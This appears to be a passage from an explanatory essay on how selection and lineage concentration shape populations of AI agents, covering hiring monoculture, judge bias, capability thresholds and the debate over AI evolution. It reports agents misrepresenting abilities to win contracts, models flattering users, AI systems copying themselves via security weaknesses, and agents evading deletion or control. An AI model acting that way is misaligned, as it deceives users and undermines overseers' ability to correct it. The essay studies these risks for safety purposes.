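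In a made-up case with three applicants, only one is good. A human reviewer ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time, and third 20% of the time. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% of the time, and third 15% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices and get the good applicant 85% of the time. If both use their own reviewers, the first firm hires the good applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's independent ranking puts the good applicant above the other remaining one 70% of the time, so one of the two firms gets the good applicant 88% of the time.

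Yet each firm does better by choosing the algorithm. If the other firm uses the algorithm, a firm gets the good applicant 42.5% of the time with the algorithm and 40.5% with its own reviewer. If the other firm uses a reviewer, the figures are 50.5% and 44%. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and together they do worse than if both had used reviewers. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the rankings, however accurate the human reviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

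Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing in their own interest get at least half of the best possible total value, for any number of firms and sources of advice. They find this reassuring, although it still allows a loss of half the value. The proof assumes that each source is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. The loss is unlimited if sources can violate this condition by any amount. A fault inherited from a common ancestor could violate it, so the guarantee is weakest where such faults do the most damage.

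These proofs are about hiring and apply to agents only by analogy. The analogy is closest for a population whose agents review one another's work, where a second reviewer is most useful if it notices what the first missed.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and language models. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case it was correct for every firm to reject them. Kim and colleagues also mention an argument that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with offers have more choice.

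### Traits nobody rewarded

Selecting on one trait also changes traits correlated with it, as when accuracy collapsed in the token market. In the neutral version, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.78. If the relationship is linear, agents chosen for token use one standard deviation below average will also be, on average, 0.78 standard deviations below average in accuracy.

That link was easy to predict, but Pilgrim and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found less obvious links. Fine-tuning models on insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated situations, and optimising for human approval made them flatter users even when this made their answers less accurate.

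Links like these don't depend on concentration, since the same selection pressure can change every lineage in the same way. Concentration adds the risk of hitchhiking. It also makes unwanted traits harder to notice, because after a takeover no other lineages remain to compare with the winner.

A developer can choose a remedy by checking how many lineages have a bad trait. If most lineages develop the same one, the selection rule or the underlying model is probably responsible, and removing one lineage won't help. If only one lineage has the trait, the developer can edit or remove that lineage. Once one lineage has replaced the others, the developer needs stored founders or new runs to make this comparison.

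Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an experiment in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents began misrepresenting their abilities, which won them more contracts. Each agent adapted separately, so the experiment doesn't show deception spreading by descent. But if contracts also paid for copies of the winning agents, deceptive lineages would have an advantage.

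### Dangerous agents behind a safe average

A population's average can stay far below a danger threshold after one lineage has crossed it. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any agent that can complete at least 50% of a set of dangerous hacking tasks. Of 100 agents, 90 each complete 15% of the tasks, and the other ten, all from one lineage, each complete 65%. The average is only 20%. If these scores stayed the same, it wouldn't reach 50% until the dangerous lineage made up 70% of the population.

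Random testing could also miss the problem, since a random sample of five agents has a 58% chance of including none of the ten. Testing only the largest lineage would miss them too. The developer should instead test the agents most likely to be dangerous in every lineage, however small, and look especially closely at lineages with a large share of recent gains on related tasks.

The best agent on ordinary tasks may not be the most dangerous one, so a quick test of all the agents on a few dangerous tasks is a better way to choose which ones to test fully on fresh tasks. If the agents can work together, the developer should also test them as a group, since they may cross the threshold together even if none does alone.

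The ten agents in this example are made up, but scores in real runs can be similarly uneven. In the Polyglot run of Population-Centered Evolution, eight children scored far higher than the other twelve. Those tasks were harmless, but an average score on dangerous abilities could hide the strongest agents in the same way.

### Influence over later copying

A successful lineage may affect which agents get copied next. In *Economy of Minds*, an agent's wealth leads directly to offspring. In Harris's model of self-designing AI, the traits of later systems depend on how well earlier ones designed and spread their descendants. The model doesn't measure existing AI companies.

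The evidence for influence through evaluation is better. Kim and colleagues had language models act as judges, grading other models' answers against the judges' own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

A simple calculation shows how this could help a dominant lineage. A judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives candidates a mark for each answer that matches its own. Two candidates both answer the same 70 of those 80 questions correctly and get the other 30 questions wrong. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the candidate related to the judge gives the same wrong answer 18 times, and the other candidate does so 7 times. The judge therefore gives the related candidate 88 marks and the other 77, although they are equally accurate.

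If a lineage's higher marks lead to more copies of its agents, and later judges come from the same population, its advantage can grow even if no agent tries to help its relatives. No study described here has followed this loop to the point where one lineage takes over the population. A developer can break the loop by scoring agents with reliable tests or against human-checked answers, or weaken it by using judges that make different mistakes.

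### The case for one lineage

Concentration can also make a population much safer if one faulty agent is enough to cause a disaster, for example by leaking a password that controls the whole system. In the table of inherited faults, at least one agent fails 88% of the time with 20 independent lineages, compared with 10% with a single lineage.

A single lineage is also easier to inspect when its members are similar. Suppose a team has 100 hours to look for defects, and every 10 hours spent on a lineage halves the chance of missing its defect. Spending all 100 hours on one lineage leaves a 0.1% chance of missing the defect. Splitting them evenly over 20 lineages leaves a 71% chance of missing the defect in any given lineage, since each gets only five hours. If the team repairs every defect it finds, an average of 1.4 agents in the 20-lineage population will still fail, compared with 0.002 in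 the single-lineage population.

Keeping a population diverse can preserve harmful variants as well as useful ones. A selection rule that protects unusual agents may also protect one that has found an unusual way to cheat. If an archive never deletes agents, a dangerous one can return long after its descendants have disappeared from use.

Whether concentration is safer than separate lineages depends mainly on how many agents have to fail to cause serious harm, and on whether inspectors can find the fault. If one failure is enough and inspection works well, concentration is safer. If the system can survive a few failures but not many at once, separate lineages are safer, especially against faults that inspectors are likely to miss. If the harm is proportional to the number of failing agents, ancestry changes the worst case but not the average harm.

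A developer can get some of both benefits by using one well-inspected lineage for most work and a few others as checkers. If the main lineage turns out to have a serious fault, one of the stored alternatives can replace it.

### The dispute over evolving AI

So far the developer has been able to choose which agents to keep, but researchers disagree about how long this will last. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources.

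Boudry and Friederich (2025) replied in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development is closer to domestication, because people choose which systems to copy and prefer obedient ones. They agreed with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where that control erodes. They are less confident that breeding is safe. Farmers select animals for traits that don't affect their control over the animals, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind it. But developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it better at deceiving people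 and escaping control.

Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The example is narrow, because a chess program can't act outside its game.

The two sides also disagree about decentralised development. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that when many people copy and alter open models, the result is more like an ecosystem than like breeding. Boudry compares these people to many separate dog breeders, whose different aims make it less likely that one selfish type will emerge. Data on lineage shares could test part of his claim, but neither side provides any. But many developers may want the same thing, such as lower token costs, in which case their separate choices would push AI in one direction.

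Both sides accept that incomplete control can favour the agents that are hardest to remove. Suppose 1,000 unauthorised agents are running, and ten of them can avoid deletion. A clean-up that deletes 95% of the others raises the share of evasive agents from 1% to 17%, and a second clean-up raises it to 80%. If those ten are relatives, the clean-ups have also concentrated the population in one lineage. But only about 12 agents remain, so the clean-ups still help unless the survivors can multiply again.

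In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, 1,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders selected animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Their success shows that selection by behaviour can produce useful animals, but not that it can rule out a rare disaster.

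Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security weaknesses. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Given the possible harm, they want regulation before the danger is certain. Boudry objects that such precaution can ignore the benefits lost by delaying a technology, but he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects some to escape eventually and start a long contest with defenders, much as computer viruses have.

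The evidence for uncontrolled evolution comes mainly from simpler systems. In Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved without anyone designing them. Applying this result to language-model agents outside a laboratory is still an argument by analogy. Kim and colleagues found correlated errors, and accuracy collapsed in the token market, but neither experiment involved agents escaping human control.

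The agents in the token market were domesticated by Boudry's standard, because the experimenters wrote the rules and did all the copying. The market still favoured agents that gave useless answers, so human control of reproduction isn't enough if the selection rule rewards the wrong thing. None of these agents pursued its own interest, which fits the view in Ramsey and Tao's *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (2026).

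Hammond and colleagues ask in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) whether making each model safe is enough to control the systems built from many of them. Pilgrim and colleagues connect their result to this question. Testing the underlying model once at the start would not have revealed the effects of selection among prompts in the token market.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes a more practical way to decide when evolution needs controls. Regulators would check whether a system can create new copies, pass on changes, produce variations, respond to selection and act on the outside world. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models, and would have to meet fixed conditions before release, such as preventing agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own and being able to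 revoke any variant. The paper doesn't propose a concentration measure, but the lineage records would be enough to calculate each lineage's share of running copies if they also showed which copies were running at any given time.
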